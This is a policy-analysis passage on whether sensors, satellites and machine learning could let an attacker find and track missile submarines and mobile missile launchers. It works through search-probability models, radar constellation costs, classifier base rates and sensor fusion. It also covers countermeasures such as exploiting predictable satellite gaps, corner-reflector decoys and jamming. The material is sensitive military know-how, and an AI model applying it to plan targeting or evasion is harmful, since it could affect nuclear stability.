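Stefanick uses this model to estimate how a wartime search for Russian or Chinese missile submarines might go. Ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of their home waters. Each missile submarine stays in its own region of 600,000 square kilometres. The Americans know the boundaries and send two attack submarines to each region. They search at 10 kilometres an hour to stay quiet, detect every target that comes within 10 kilometres, have no false alarms and meet no opposition.

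Each pair covers 9,600 square kilometres a day, so *A*/*vw* is 62.5 days, which is also the average time to find one submarine. Stefanick puts the chance of finding a given submarine within 180 days at 95 per cent, and the chance of finding all five at 77 per cent, which is 0.95<sup>5</sup>. His 95 per cent implies an average search of 60 days, because 1 − exp(−180/60) is 0.95. The table below uses the unrounded 62.5 days, so its results differ slightly from his.

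| Days of searching | Chance of finding a given submarine | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 30 | 38% | 0.8% |
| 60 | 62% | 9% |
| 180 | 94% | 75% |
| 365 | 99.7% | 99% |

Stefanick rounds the chance that the Americans would find all five submarines within 60 days to about 10 per cent, and gives a 28 per cent chance that they would have found only one or two by then. On average, finding the last submarine would take 143 days.

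Most of the assumptions favour the hunters, and the detection range may too. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites gave an American ship's towed array a range of only 1 to 6 kilometres against a slow submarine in the Miyako Strait, between two of Japan's southern islands. The result is sensitive to this range. If machine learning gained the hunters 3 decibels, their chance of finding all five submarines in 60 days would rise from 9 to 23 per cent with spherical spreading, or to 45 per cent where the sea traps sound and the range doubles. If the missile submarines became 10 decibels quieter, the chance of finding all five in 180 days would drop from 75 to 8 per cent, again with spherical spreading.

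False alarms also slow the search. If the hunters spent 12 hours investigating a false contact for every 24 hours of searching, the search would take 50 per cent longer. Their chance of finding all five within 180 days would fall from 75 to 45 per cent.

### Turning contacts into tracks

When a sensor detects something, it can send a contact report with a time, an estimated position and an area of uncertainty, the patch of sea in which the target probably lies. Tracking software links contacts that could have come from one moving submarine. The area of uncertainty grows until the next contact arrives. The table assumes a submarine with a top speed of 10 kilometres an hour, and sensors that produce one false contact per 10,000 square kilometres on each scan.

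| Time since last contact | Area where the submarine could be | False contacts expected in that area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 314 km² | 0.03 |
| 6 hours | 11,300 km² | 1 |
| 24 hours | 181,000 km² | 18 |

After an hour, a new contact in the area is probably the submarine. After a day, the software has to pick the real contact out from 18 false ones, and the sensors may not have detected the submarine at all. If the software picks wrongly, it will look for the next contact in the wrong place. It can also join unrelated false contacts into a believable path, called a false track. Stefanick warns that false tracks can multiply quickly and that operators cannot tell them from real ones.

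He cites a 1988 conference paper on the theoretical limits of such software. Above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking algorithm can become unstable and lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. This happens partly because a doubtful match makes the submarine's position less certain, so the software has to accept contacts from a larger area next time. That area contains more false contacts, which make the next match even more doubtful. A faster computer can compare more possible paths, but it cannot choose between paths that fit the data equally well. The threshold differs between systems because it depends on how often the sensors look, how often they miss the target and how the target moves.

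Machine learning could help by rejecting false contacts before they reach the tracking software. Another approach, called track-before-detect, combines raw data from many sensors before deciding whether a submarine is present. Stefanick expects it to give more accurate tracks in noisy water. But the sensors have to send far more data, which is practical over a seabed cable and very difficult for a drone that communicates by sound.

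An attacker also needs to track all the submarines at once. If it could track each of five submarines 90 per cent of the time, and lost each one independently of the others, it would track all five together only 59 per cent of the time.

### Following submarines from port

A navy can avoid the random search if its attack submarine waits near an enemy port and follows a missile submarine out to sea. The United States did this for much of the Cold War. The Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I* explains how satellites and radio intercepts gave warning that a Soviet submarine was preparing to leave. The US Navy then used seabed hydrophones off northern Norway, and between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to track it and direct an American attack submarine to it.

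Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* describes one of the best of these operations, a 77-day voyage in 1978 on which USS *Batfish* trailed a Soviet submarine that, as far as anyone knows, never detected it. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled in an interview quoted by Stefanick that the navy knew where all the Soviet missile submarines were and had attack submarines trailing those at sea. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Austin Long and Brendan Green conclude from the American record against submarines and mobile missiles that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts admit.

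American tracking also failed at times. According to the Submarine Force Museum, some Soviet missile submarines reached the Atlantic and Pacific undetected, and American crews sometimes lost the ones they were following. In 1986, USS *Augusta* was trailing one Soviet submarine when it reportedly collided with another, a missile submarine that *Augusta*'s crew had not noticed. The museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* adds that the Soviet navy normally kept only a small part of its fleet at sea and planned to send out the rest in a crisis. Tracking the few boats on patrol in peacetime therefore did not prove that the United States could have followed the whole fleet in a war.

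The Soviet navy also had at least one success. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) says a Soviet attack submarine followed an American missile submarine for six days. It also describes a declassified CIA report on Soviet tracking equipment that did not use sonar. But according to Stefanick, the CIA judged in 1972 that the Soviet navy probably considered trailing Western missile submarines unworkable.

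American success in hunting Soviet submarines depended on how noisy those submarines were. In *The Third Battle*, Cote (2000) calls 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" of American submarine hunting, and the 1980s "Acoustic Parity". A pursuer using passive sonar has to keep manoeuvring to judge its distance from the target. To keep up while doing this, it may need to travel faster than the target, which makes it noisier. If the target is about as quiet as the pursuer, the pursuer also has to stay closer, which raises the risk of collision. Stefanick concludes that long covert pursuit is unreliable when the pursuer has no advantage in quietness or speed, and thinks it very unlikely that the United States will regain its Cold War advantage over Russia or China.

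The US Navy's attack submarine force in the Atlantic and Pacific also shrank from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. Sending ten submarines to the Russian bastions and ten to the Chinese ones would occupy 40 per cent of the fleet for months, just when a war over Taiwan, for example, would require those submarines to sink ships and protect aircraft carriers.

### American, Russian and Chinese patrol areas

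American missile submarines patrol the open Atlantic and Pacific alone. Ten hunters with the same 10-kilometre range, searching 30 million square kilometres, would need 625 days on average to find a given submarine and would have a 9 per cent chance of finding it within 60 days. If eight submarines were at sea, the chance of finding them all within 60 days would be less than one in a hundred million. That last figure holds only if each discovery is independent of the others. A new sensor that worked against one American submarine would probably work against its sister ships too, so an unexpected advance in sensors is a greater danger than a lucky search. Even so, Stefanick considers these submarines essentially invulnerable at sea for at least the next 20 years.

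Russia and China rely on bastions, sea areas near home where ships, aircraft, mines and attack submarines protect the missile submarines. Their boats have been easier to detect, and their ports are close to American allies. Long-range missiles make bastions practical because the submarines do not have to cross an ocean to fire. The US Navy's director of intelligence told a congressional commission that China's current missile submarines can reach parts of the United States from inside the First Island Chain (Brookes, 2026). He expects the next class, the Type 096, to be able to reach large parts of the country from protected waters.

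Russia's bastions probably lie in the Barents and Kara seas in the Arctic and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. Growing ship traffic has been raising the noise in the Barents Sea by about 10 decibels a decade, which makes it harder for either side to hear submarines. But Finland's entry into NATO has put alliance territory within 200 kilometres of Russia's northern submarine bases, and Finland now lets American intelligence aircraft fly over the country.

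China's situation is more difficult. Its missile submarines use the South China Sea and probably the Yellow Sea, and Brookes reports that Chinese military academics worry about American surveillance detecting submarines as they leave port. Once they are at sea, the water hides them unevenly. East of Hainan, where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels. With spherical spreading, that changes the detection range by a factor of 10 to 30, so a hunter cannot rely on a fixed sweep width. The simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* suggest that by 2070–2099 warming will make submarines moderately harder to hear in the Philippine Sea and the Sea of Japan, but will make no significant difference in the South China Sea.

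### China's seabed sensors and underwater drones

China is building sensor networks in these waters and developing large underwater drones. Horowitz (2026) describes the planned "Transparent Ocean" network in *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony for a US congressional commission's hearing in March 2026. Buoys would relay the sensors' data by satellite, mobile phone signals or sound, and an AI system that Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain" would combine the data. Horowitz finds that the network is still in research and prototyping. He thinks poor underwater communications make an AI-enabled transparent ocean unlikely, but he expects a growing challenge to the US Navy in narrower waters such as the Taiwan Strait.

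Seif (2026), the commander of the American submarine force, took a similar view at the same hearing. In *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*, he expects China's sensors to narrow the margin by which American submarines escape detection near chokepoints and important operating areas, without making the whole sea transparent. He has reasons to defend his submarines' reputation and to press for more money, but geography supports his distinction between these places and the wider sea. A row of sensors only has to span a strait, whereas an ocean search has to cover an area.

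China has made more progress on underwater drones than on its network. Sullivan (2026) counts at least five models of extra-large underwater drone in service or under development, for surveillance, mine warfare and hunting submarines. According to Horowitz, China has been testing two even larger designs in the South China Sea, each about 40 metres long, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. The largest American underwater drone, the Orca, is 26 metres long and has a range of 12,000 kilometres. Horowitz warns that public information is limited and that it is unclear whether the Chinese drones match their descriptions.

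These claims weaken one of Stefanick's arguments. He doubted that drones could follow missile submarines, partly because the drones would run out of energy. A Chinese study he cites estimated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which would take about 12 days. If the new drones can cover their claimed range at 10 kilometres an hour, they could keep going for 77 days.

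Endurance matters because drones that could not last a whole patrol would have to hand over the pursuit to one another. Stefanick assumes that they could call each other from 10 kilometres away, which is generous for drones trying to stay hidden. Even then, it would take about 100,000 drones to keep a replacement within reach anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean. A drone that could last a whole patrol would not need replacements, but it would still have to stay quiet, keep up with the submarine and work out the submarine's position from sound alone. Existing long-range drones use noisy diesel engines, and a nuclear-powered drone would need the same costly quieting as a submarine. The remaining obstacle is therefore quiet pursuit, which none of the published Chinese figures cover.

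### Why new technology may help the defender more

Stefanick's central argument is that the same advances do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them. A defender working near its own coast can use cables, shore power and short supply lines. It doesn't have to hide, so it can use active sonar freely, with a few loud transmitters and many silent receivers. It can also keep enemy aircraft and ships away while its own aircraft and ships search for intruders.

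The search formula also applies to the hunter, because an attack submarine looking for its target may pass within range of the defender's sensors. If two random events happen at average rates *a* and *b*, the first happens before the second with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose one American submarine can detect a missile submarine 10 kilometres away, and the defender has scattered 20 sensors across the area. If each sensor can detect the American submarine at 5 kilometres, about the range Stefanick cites for one type of active sonar in the Yellow Sea, the defender has a 91 per cent chance of detecting the hunter first. If each sensor has a range of only 500 metres, the chance falls to 50 per cent. The defender's advantage therefore depends on how well its sensors work against some of the quietest submarines in the world, which no public evidence shows.

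A hunter that finds a missile submarine first can still be detected during the chase, because the missile submarine can lead it over seabed sensors. Cold War analysts called this practice delousing.

Machine learning may favour the defender as well. The defender's fixed sensors record the same stretch of sea continuously, and it can label the recordings for training because it knows where its own vessels were. A distant attacker has trouble collecting such data. Decoys are also cheap to make, since a loudspeaker can play a recording of a real submarine. At long range, shallow water removes much of the high-frequency sound that might give the recording away. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 kilometres, though outsiders cannot confirm whether it is in service.

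Attackers can use some of the same tools. Stefanick cites a study from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that recommends decoys, jamming and drones to help American submarines fight their way into bastions. The defender's advantage comes largely from controlling the air and sea surface above the bastion. In a long war, the defender could lose that control, along with the cables and shore stations its sensors need.

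### Single patrols and narrow exits

Stefanick's paper deals only with the American, Russian and Chinese fleets, and his argument is weaker for a state with one missile submarine at sea. Ten hunters searching 3 million square kilometres for 60 days would have a 62 per cent chance of finding a single submarine, but a 9 per cent chance of finding all five if there were five. Britain may have only one at sea, but it can use a much larger area of ocean. Over 10 million square kilometres, the chance of finding one submarine would fall to 25 per cent, and lower still if the hunters' detection range against a quiet British submarine were under 10 kilometres. If Britain sent out a second submarine in a crisis, the chance of finding both would be about 6 per cent.

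A patient attacker could also try to follow each patrol from port. With a 2 per cent chance of success each time, it would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 patrols. But this is a poor basis for a planned attack, because the attacker would have to want a war at the moment it succeeded. A state that keeps several submarines at sea faces almost none of this danger, because the attacker would have to follow all of them at once.

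Narrow exits favour the country that controls the nearby coast, which is often not the submarine's owner. The Miyako Strait, the main route from the East China Sea to the open Pacific, is about 250 kilometres wide. The Chinese study of American sonar estimated that a large seabed array there could detect a slow submarine's steady tones at 30 to 63 kilometres, so at the lower figure five arrays would span the strait. At the study's most pessimistic figure, 5 kilometres for broadband noise, it would take 25. A rich country could afford either number, and Japan and the United States already have sensors there. A Chinese missile submarine can avoid the strait by staying in its bastion, though it still has to leave port to get there.

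American missile submarines face a milder form of the same problem. They have to travel on the surface near their bases before they can dive, and the navy gives them armed escorts. Brookes reports that Chinese designers have proposed underwater drones that might target submarines as they leave port. Peck (2026), in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones*, reports that the navy is looking for better ways to protect the submarines and their shore installations. Companies are also adapting sonar to find underwater drones, and TechRadar's *This company wants to stop underwater drones and even submarines* describes one system's use in a US Navy exercise in 2026. An attacker trying to follow every American missile submarine from port would have to get past these defences repeatedly, and one failure would leave a submarine with dozens of warheads untracked in the open ocean.

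## Finding mobile missile launchers with satellites, image recognition and radio signals

A missile launcher on land has far less cover than a submarine in seawater because light and radio waves travel easily through air. A satellite hundreds of kilometres up can photograph a truck. Cloud, darkness and movement protect the launcher, as do the many other vehicles that look similar from above. An attacker has to collect images at the right moments, distinguish the launcher from other trucks, and repeat both steps before it drives away.

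### What cameras and radars can see

An ordinary satellite camera records reflected sunlight, so it can't see the ground at night or through cloud. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, says that smoke also blocks the view and that adversaries have often used bad weather to hide their movements. If half the daylight hours in a region are cloudy, cameras can work there only about a quarter of the time, however many satellites carry them. Infrared cameras detect heat, so they work in the dark, but thick cloud blocks them too.

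Radar provides its own illumination, and its microwaves pass through cloud, though heavy rain or snow can spoil the results. *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007), by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), explains the two techniques that a search for launchers would need.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces an image by combining echoes received at many points along a satellite's orbit, as if one much longer antenna had received them all. This is necessary because the beam from the real antenna is far too wide to show a truck. With an antenna 16 metres long and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, the beam is nearly 2 kilometres wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. To get a resolution of 1 metre at that distance, the satellite has to collect echoes along about 15 kilometres of its orbit, which takes about 2 seconds. A resolution of 0.1 metres takes about 150 kilometres and 20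 seconds, so a satellite taking sharper images covers much less ground in the same time.

SAR handles moving vehicles badly. The computer uses small shifts in the frequency of each echo to locate its source along the satellite's path. A truck driving towards the radar adds its own shift, so the computer puts it in the wrong place. At a distance of 1,000 kilometres, a truck approaching at 36 kilometres an hour appears about 1.4 kilometres from its true position, and its image may also smear.

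Moving-target radar, or GMTI (ground moving-target indication), makes use of that same shift. It looks for echoes whose frequency differs from that of the ground around them and marks each one as a dot on a map. The difficulty is that, seen from the satellite, the ground itself rushes past at about 24,000 kilometres an hour. Different parts of the beam meet the ground at slightly different angles, so the ground's echoes cover a range of frequencies, and a slow vehicle's echo is lost among them. As a rough rule, the slowest speed that stands clear of the ground is

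*v* = λ*V* / 2*L*

where λ is the wavelength, *V* is the satellite's speed and *L* is the length of the antenna. For the 16-metre antenna this gives about 25 kilometres an hour, and for a 25-metre antenna about 16. Only motion towards or away from the radar counts, so a truck driving across the line of sight can go faster and still be missed. Engineers can reduce the problem with software that estimates the statistical pattern of the ground's echoes and subtracts it. CBO found that its smaller radars would need such software to work near its theoretical limit to detect vehicles slower than about 32 kilometres an hour.

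Moving-target radar detects a launcher only while it is moving, and shows it as a dot that could be any vehicle. An attacker would have to track the dot by radar, switch to imaging when it stops, and be sure that the vehicle in the image is the one tracked by radar. Neither method can detect a launcher inside a tunnel or garage.

### How many radar satellites tracking would take

In 2007 the US military was planning a system called Space Radar, and CBO compared four possible designs, all orbiting at 1,000 kilometres. The table below shows each design's cost over 20 years in 2007 dollars, the area it could image in North Korea in a day, and how long, on average, it could follow one vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour.

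| Satellites | Antenna area | Cost | Area at 1 m resolution | Area at 0.1 m resolution | Average tracking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 m² | $26–40 billion | 340,000 km² | 3,160 km² | 1–4 minutes |
| 9 | 40 m² | $35–52 billion | 606,000 km² | 5,510 km² | 1–4 minutes |
| 9 | 100 m² | $53–77 billion | 413,000 km² | 22,500 km² | 5–6 minutes |
| 21 | 40 m² | $66–94 billion | 1,270,000 km² | 12,740 km² | 1–4 minutes |

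Tracks were short partly because the satellites kept passing out of range. Even with the best signal processing, the 21-satellite design could observe a moving vehicle only 64 per cent of the time. The tracking model also included 0.5 to 2 similar vehicles per square kilometre, and the software gradually lost the ability to tell them apart. CBO concluded that these designs could show large military units on the move but were impractical for tracking individual vehicles.

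It then estimated how many satellites would be needed to find a launcher that had just fired. An infrared satellite would detect the missile's exhaust and alert the radars. The crew would need about five minutes to pack up and leave, and delays in passing on the alert would leave the radars three or four minutes to find the launcher. A 95 per cent chance of finding it would require 35 to 50 satellites, depending on the design. This scenario fits hunting short-range missiles such as Iraq's in 1991, when aircraft might still prevent a launcher from firing again. A state planning a disarming strike has a harder task because it must find the launchers before any of them fires, with no exhaust to show where to look.

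*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated tracking mobile launchers with radar satellites. He designed several constellations, based on what each type of radar can do and the steps needed to track a launcher, and ran repeated random trials to see how often each would detect one. He also calculated how the searcher's uncertainty about a launcher's position grows between detections. An attacker could make up for some of that uncertainty by covering the whole area where the launcher might be with weapons, so he modeled attacks on a major nuclear power and a lesser one, based on real forces, to find out how good the tracking had to be. Tracking launchers well enough took at least 50 satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that the other side had countermeasures that were cheap or already available,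 and judged it unlikely that space radar would undermine mobile missiles.

The two sets of costs are fairly close. In CBO's estimates, expanding from nine small satellites to 21 adds $2.6–3.5 billion per extra satellite. At that rate, 50 satellites would cost roughly $140–195 billion in 2007 dollars, or about $180–255 billion in 2021 dollars.

Gaps in satellite coverage matter more than average coverage suggests, because the other side can predict them. The Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), an unsigned research proposal, makes this its main objection to claims that a small constellation could track launchers. Satellites follow known orbits, so a crew can hide while one is overhead and drive when none is. In a 20-minute gap, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 13 kilometres, an area of about 560 square kilometres.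 At the vehicle densities in CBO's model, that area would hold between 280 and 1,100 similar vehicles. The searcher can rule out some routes by searching them, but a launcher that moves only during gaps can avoid being found again as long as it can hide when satellites pass over.

### Cheaper satellites and the new constellations

Satellites have become far cheaper since CBO made its estimates. Fetter and Sankaran compare a French imaging satellite of the late 1980s, which weighed 1,800 kilograms and cost $200 million, with one of Planet's SkySats, which weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and takes much sharper pictures. SpaceX's Starlink communication satellites cost about $250,000 each. Launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy.

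Cheaper launches alone would not greatly reduce the cost of space radar. At the Falcon Heavy's rate, a five-tonne satellite would cost $7.5 million to launch, while CBO allowed more than $1 billion to buy and launch each satellite in its largest constellation. Most of any saving would have to come from the satellite, and a radar is harder to shrink than a camera. The area a radar can search in a given time depends on its power multiplied by its antenna area, divided by the square of the distance. Halving the altitude to 500 kilometres would cut the required product of power and antenna area to roughly a quarter, but each satellite would see less of the Earth, so the constellation would need more of them. Mass production makes it attractive to use more, smaller satellites. If a suitable satellite cost $100 million, 50 of them would cost $5 billion, before development, operation and replacement.

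CBO was also concerned about delays in relaying data, but this problem has almost disappeared. CBO's most demanding type of moving-target search would produce about 18 gigabits of data a second, enough to cause delays of 40 minutes to three hours on the relay satellites of the time. A single Starlink satellite can carry 20 gigabits a second.

The United States is now paying for moving-target satellites, but the largest sums are for tracking aircraft. In 2026, Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* announced a $4.16 billion agreement with SpaceX for satellites that will track airborne targets, with a constellation due by 2028. A later announcement, *Space Force accelerates SB-AMTI capabilities with multi-vendor awards*, added $615 million for Rocket Lab, STR and an unnamed company, also for satellites that track airborne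 targets. Aircraft move much faster than trucks, and a radar does not have to separate them from the ground in the same way, so a radar built to find aircraft will not necessarily find trucks.

The separate programme for ground targets is smaller and has yet to launch its own satellites. Breaking Defense's *Space Force launching sats to 'enable' GMTI ahead of mission-dedicated birds* (2025) reported that the first would launch no earlier than 2028. A general had suggested an earlier date, but the Space Force corrected her. Satellites already in orbit can help, but the Space Force built them mainly for other purposes. According to HigherGov's *Ground Moving Target Indicator (GMTI)*, a summary of US budget documents, the new radar satellites are meant to detect, track and image targets on land and at sea, day or night and in any weather, and to support long-range strikes. In September 2026,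 Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches* reported that the Space Force had set up its first operational unit for this kind of tracking.

Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026) reports that the budget request for the 2027 financial year includes about $1 billion to buy satellites for ground targets and $7 billion for airborne ones. Another $1.06 billion is for a research budget that no longer has the word "ground" in its name, so it may now pay for both. The technical details are classified, as is any contribution from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the US spy-satellite agency. At CBO's prices, $1 billion would buy less than one satellite a year, but if each cost $100 million, it would buy ten, and the United States could have 50 within five years.

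China has also expanded its satellite fleet quickly. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2024 report that it had launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to use them for surveillance and targeting. However, China seems more interested in finding other targets than mobile missiles. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) judged that it was concentrating on ships and aircraft. The United States is sending mobile launchers with non-nuclear missiles to the Pacific. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) treats their survival against Chinese forces as an open question.

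The cost MacDonald estimated is therefore a weaker obstacle than it was in 2021, at least for the United States. His estimate of how many satellites are needed has held up better, since it depends largely on the geometry of orbits, and a cheaper satellite still passes over the horizon in a few minutes. His point about countermeasures does not depend on the price of satellites.

### Picking a launcher out of the traffic

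CBO made two simplifying assumptions that may not hold with machine learning. It assumed that nobody could reliably tell a launcher from other vehicles once the launcher had left its firing position, and its tracking model ignored features of the radar echo that might identify the vehicle. An image classifier could help with both. If it recognised the same launcher after a gap in coverage, the searcher could resume tracking it.

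Image resolution limits the detail available to a classifier. A large launcher is about 20 metres long and 3 metres wide, so it fills about 60 pixels in a radar image with a resolution of 1 metre and about 6,000 at 0.1 metres. The coarser image might be enough to pick out long vehicles, but distinguishing a launcher from a crane or a fuel tanker may require the finer one. CBO's nine small satellites could cover only about a hundredth as much ground at 0.1 metres as at 1 metre. A sensible system would therefore search with coarse images, then take finer ones of anything suspicious.

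Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 launchers and 500,000 other trucks. A classifier correctly flags 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other trucks. It flags 190 launchers and 500 other trucks, so about 28 per cent of the vehicles it flags are launchers. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other trucks, it flags 5,000 of them, and under 4 per cent of the vehicles it flags are launchers.

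Expressing the same result as odds makes it easier to add other evidence. Before anyone looks at an image, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 2,500. A flag from the classifier multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.95/0.001, or 950. The new odds are 0.38 to 1, a probability of about 28 per cent. Any other evidence can multiply the odds again if it is independent of the classifier's flag.

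| How the searcher looks | Launchers reported | Trucks reported | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, 0.1% false alarms | 190 | 500 | 28% |
| One look, 1% false alarms | 190 | 5,000 | 4% |
| Two independent looks, 0.1% | 180 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |
| Two independent looks, 1% | 180 | 50 | 78% |
| Two looks, 0.1%, but half the falsely flagged trucks fool the classifier both times | 180 | 250 | 42% |
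| One look near missile bases, 0.1% | 171 | 25 | 87% |

In the two-look cases, the searcher keeps only vehicles flagged both times, which raises the number of missed launchers from 10 to about 20. As with two different sensors, the second look helps much less if the errors in the two looks are related. The searcher also has to know that both looks show the same vehicle, which is hard if it has moved.

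The last row covers a hypothetical case in which 180 of the 200 launchers and 25,000 of the trucks are near known bases. Searching only near those bases removes most of the false alarms but misses the other 20 launchers. Analysts can also use vehicle movements to narrow the search. A heavy vehicle that left a missile base overnight in a convoy with guards and fuel trucks is far more likely to be a launcher than one parked outside a factory. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, argues that analysts can narrow the search area using what they know of an enemy's doctrine, habits and past locations, and can then check the classifier's reports themselves.

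Checking is practical if there are few enough reports. If each takes five minutes, 50 analysts could get through 690 reports in a little over an hour, during which a launcher could travel more than 40 kilometres. They would need almost nine hours for 5,190 reports, and by then the launcher could have travelled more than 300 kilometres. A false-alarm rate that looks tolerable in a laboratory can therefore produce so many reports that they are no longer useful by the time analysts confirm them.

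Habits are also a poor guide if the other side changes them in a crisis. According to Bracken, no country has ever sent its whole mobile missile force out of its peacetime bases. An attacker would have to recognise a pattern of movement it had never seen, just when most of the launchers had left their usual locations.

Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson had argued that there were too few pictures of launchers to train a reliable classifier. Kallenborn replied that drones, spies and other sources could supply more, and that states with better intelligence services would have better training data, which outsiders could not assess. Engineers can also create artificial pictures from a three-dimensional model of a launcher, using any angles and lighting they want, but they can't include disguises that the other side has kept hidden.

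In the US Air Force experiment that Fetter and Sankaran describe, the program's overconfidence was a bigger problem than its errors. A poor classifier with accurate confidence estimates would still be useful, because analysts could discount its reports. This one indicated a 90 per cent success rate when it was right about 25 per cent of the time. That means it gave odds of 9 to 1 when the true odds were about 1 to 3, overstating them by a factor of about 27. An analyst who multiplied the odds from two independent reports with the same flaw would overstate the combined odds by a factor of more than 700.

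### Locating radio transmissions

Satellites can also find a crew when it uses its radio. If three satellites flying in a group pick up the same transmission, the nearest one receives it first. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so if one satellite receives the signal ten millionths of a second before another, it is 3 kilometres closer to the transmitter. The points on the ground that fit this difference form a curve. A second pair of satellites gives another curve, and the transmitter is where the two cross. The satellites also move at slightly different speeds relative to the transmitter, so they receive slightly different frequencies, which give analysts more curves to compare.

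How accurately satellites can locate a radio transmitter depends on how precisely they time its signal and how far apart they are. If they are 500 kilometres from the transmitter and 100 kilometres from each other, a timing error of one ten-millionth of a second shifts the estimated position by about 150 metres, which is still accurate enough to aim a camera or an imaging radar. Radio signals pass through cloud, and the receivers can cover a wide area at once, so they make up for some of the weaknesses of imaging.

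Private companies now sell this kind of information. Breaking Defense's *NRO awards three new contracts for commercial satellite data* (2026) reported that the NRO had hired ICEYE, best known for its radar satellites, to locate radio transmitters. The NRO (2026) had announced a few months earlier that it was buying radio-sensing services from Sierra Nevada and infrared images from SatVu.

A disciplined missile crew can avoid most of this by not transmitting. It can still receive orders by radio, and at a prepared site it can plug into a buried cable. But when a crew stays silent, commanders may not know whether their orders have arrived or where their launchers are. Soldiers' own phones, radios in escort vehicles and a driver who calls for help after a breakdown can all give a position away.

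### Combining the sources

Paul Bracken thinks the important advance will come from combining sources, because no single technology will be enough. He describes "high touch" surveillance, in which drone video, satellites, telephone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and human informants each repeatedly detect the target. AI would direct the sensors and extract the target's location from what they collect. He compares this with Uber, which combined mobile phones, digital maps and electronic payments into a service that none of them could provide alone. He expects rapid progress because much of the technology comes from commercial companies.

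The comparison helps to explain how ordinary data can become powerful as it accumulates, but an Uber driver's phone reports its position because the driver wants customers to find the car. A missile launcher's crew is trying to hide, and its government can keep phones, private cameras and foreign drones away from the hiding places. Bracken's case is strongest when an attacker has broken into a state's computers or has informants in its missile force, because the attacker may then know where a launcher is going without searching for it.

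In the earlier example, most of the vehicles that the classifier flagged were trucks, but a moderately good radio sensor could help rule out nearly all of these trucks. Suppose satellites detect military radio signals near 80 per cent of launchers but near only 2 per cent of the wrongly flagged trucks. Keeping only the vehicles with both kinds of evidence would leave 152 launchers and 10 trucks, so 94 per cent of the remaining vehicles would be launchers. It would also discard 38 launchers that the classifier had found.

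That calculation treats the two sources as independent, but they may not be. An army truck that looks like a launcher is also more likely to carry a military radio. Two classifiers may have been trained on the same wrongly labelled pictures. An analyst who checks a location flagged by the first sensor may read an ambiguous second image as confirmation. Bad weather can make every camera miss the same launchers, leaving only radar to detect them. The Stanton Foundation proposal emphasises that only radar can watch a wide area at night and under cloud, so a state that defeats the radar reopens the gap for the whole system.

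The most troublesome common cause is deliberate deception with decoys. If the defender adds 200 decoys that look and transmit like launchers, about 152 would pass both tests. The attacker's list would then contain 152 launchers, 152 decoys and 10 ordinary trucks, so fewer than half its entries would be real launchers. A third sensor would help only if it measured something the decoys did not imitate.

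### Decoys, jamming and AI-generated signals

Moving-target radar is easy to deceive because it shows a vehicle only as a dot. Three metal plates joined at right angles form a corner that reflects radar waves straight back to the radar. At the wavelength in CBO's designs, a corner with edges only 22 centimetres long gives as strong an echo as the vehicle in its tracking calculations, so a small car carrying one could pass for a missile launcher. A detailed SAR image would show the corner as a single bright point rather than a 20-metre vehicle. A decoy that has to pass closer inspection therefore needs the right size and shape, and perhaps a warm engine to fool infrared cameras. This kind of decoy will cost more, but still far less than a missile.

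A state can also disguise real launchers as ordinary trucks. This is easier for short-range missiles that fit inside a cargo container than for an ICBM on a vehicle with eight axles. A good disguise lowers the detection rate, and a state can combine it with good decoys, which raise the number of false alarms.

Jamming works because the radar's echo is weak. When CBO's radar sends a pulse of 10,000 watts at a vehicle 1,000 kilometres away, the vehicle reflects only about four thousandths of a watt. A jammer on the ground that transmits even one watt on the same frequency is therefore far stronger than the echo. The radar can recover some of the difference by matching incoming signals to the pattern of its own pulses and by making its antenna less sensitive in the jammer's direction, so a real jammer would need more than one watt. Satellites could also locate the jammer from its radio transmissions.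 But a few jammers could obscure a large area, and an attacker who located them would still not know which trucks in that area carried missiles.

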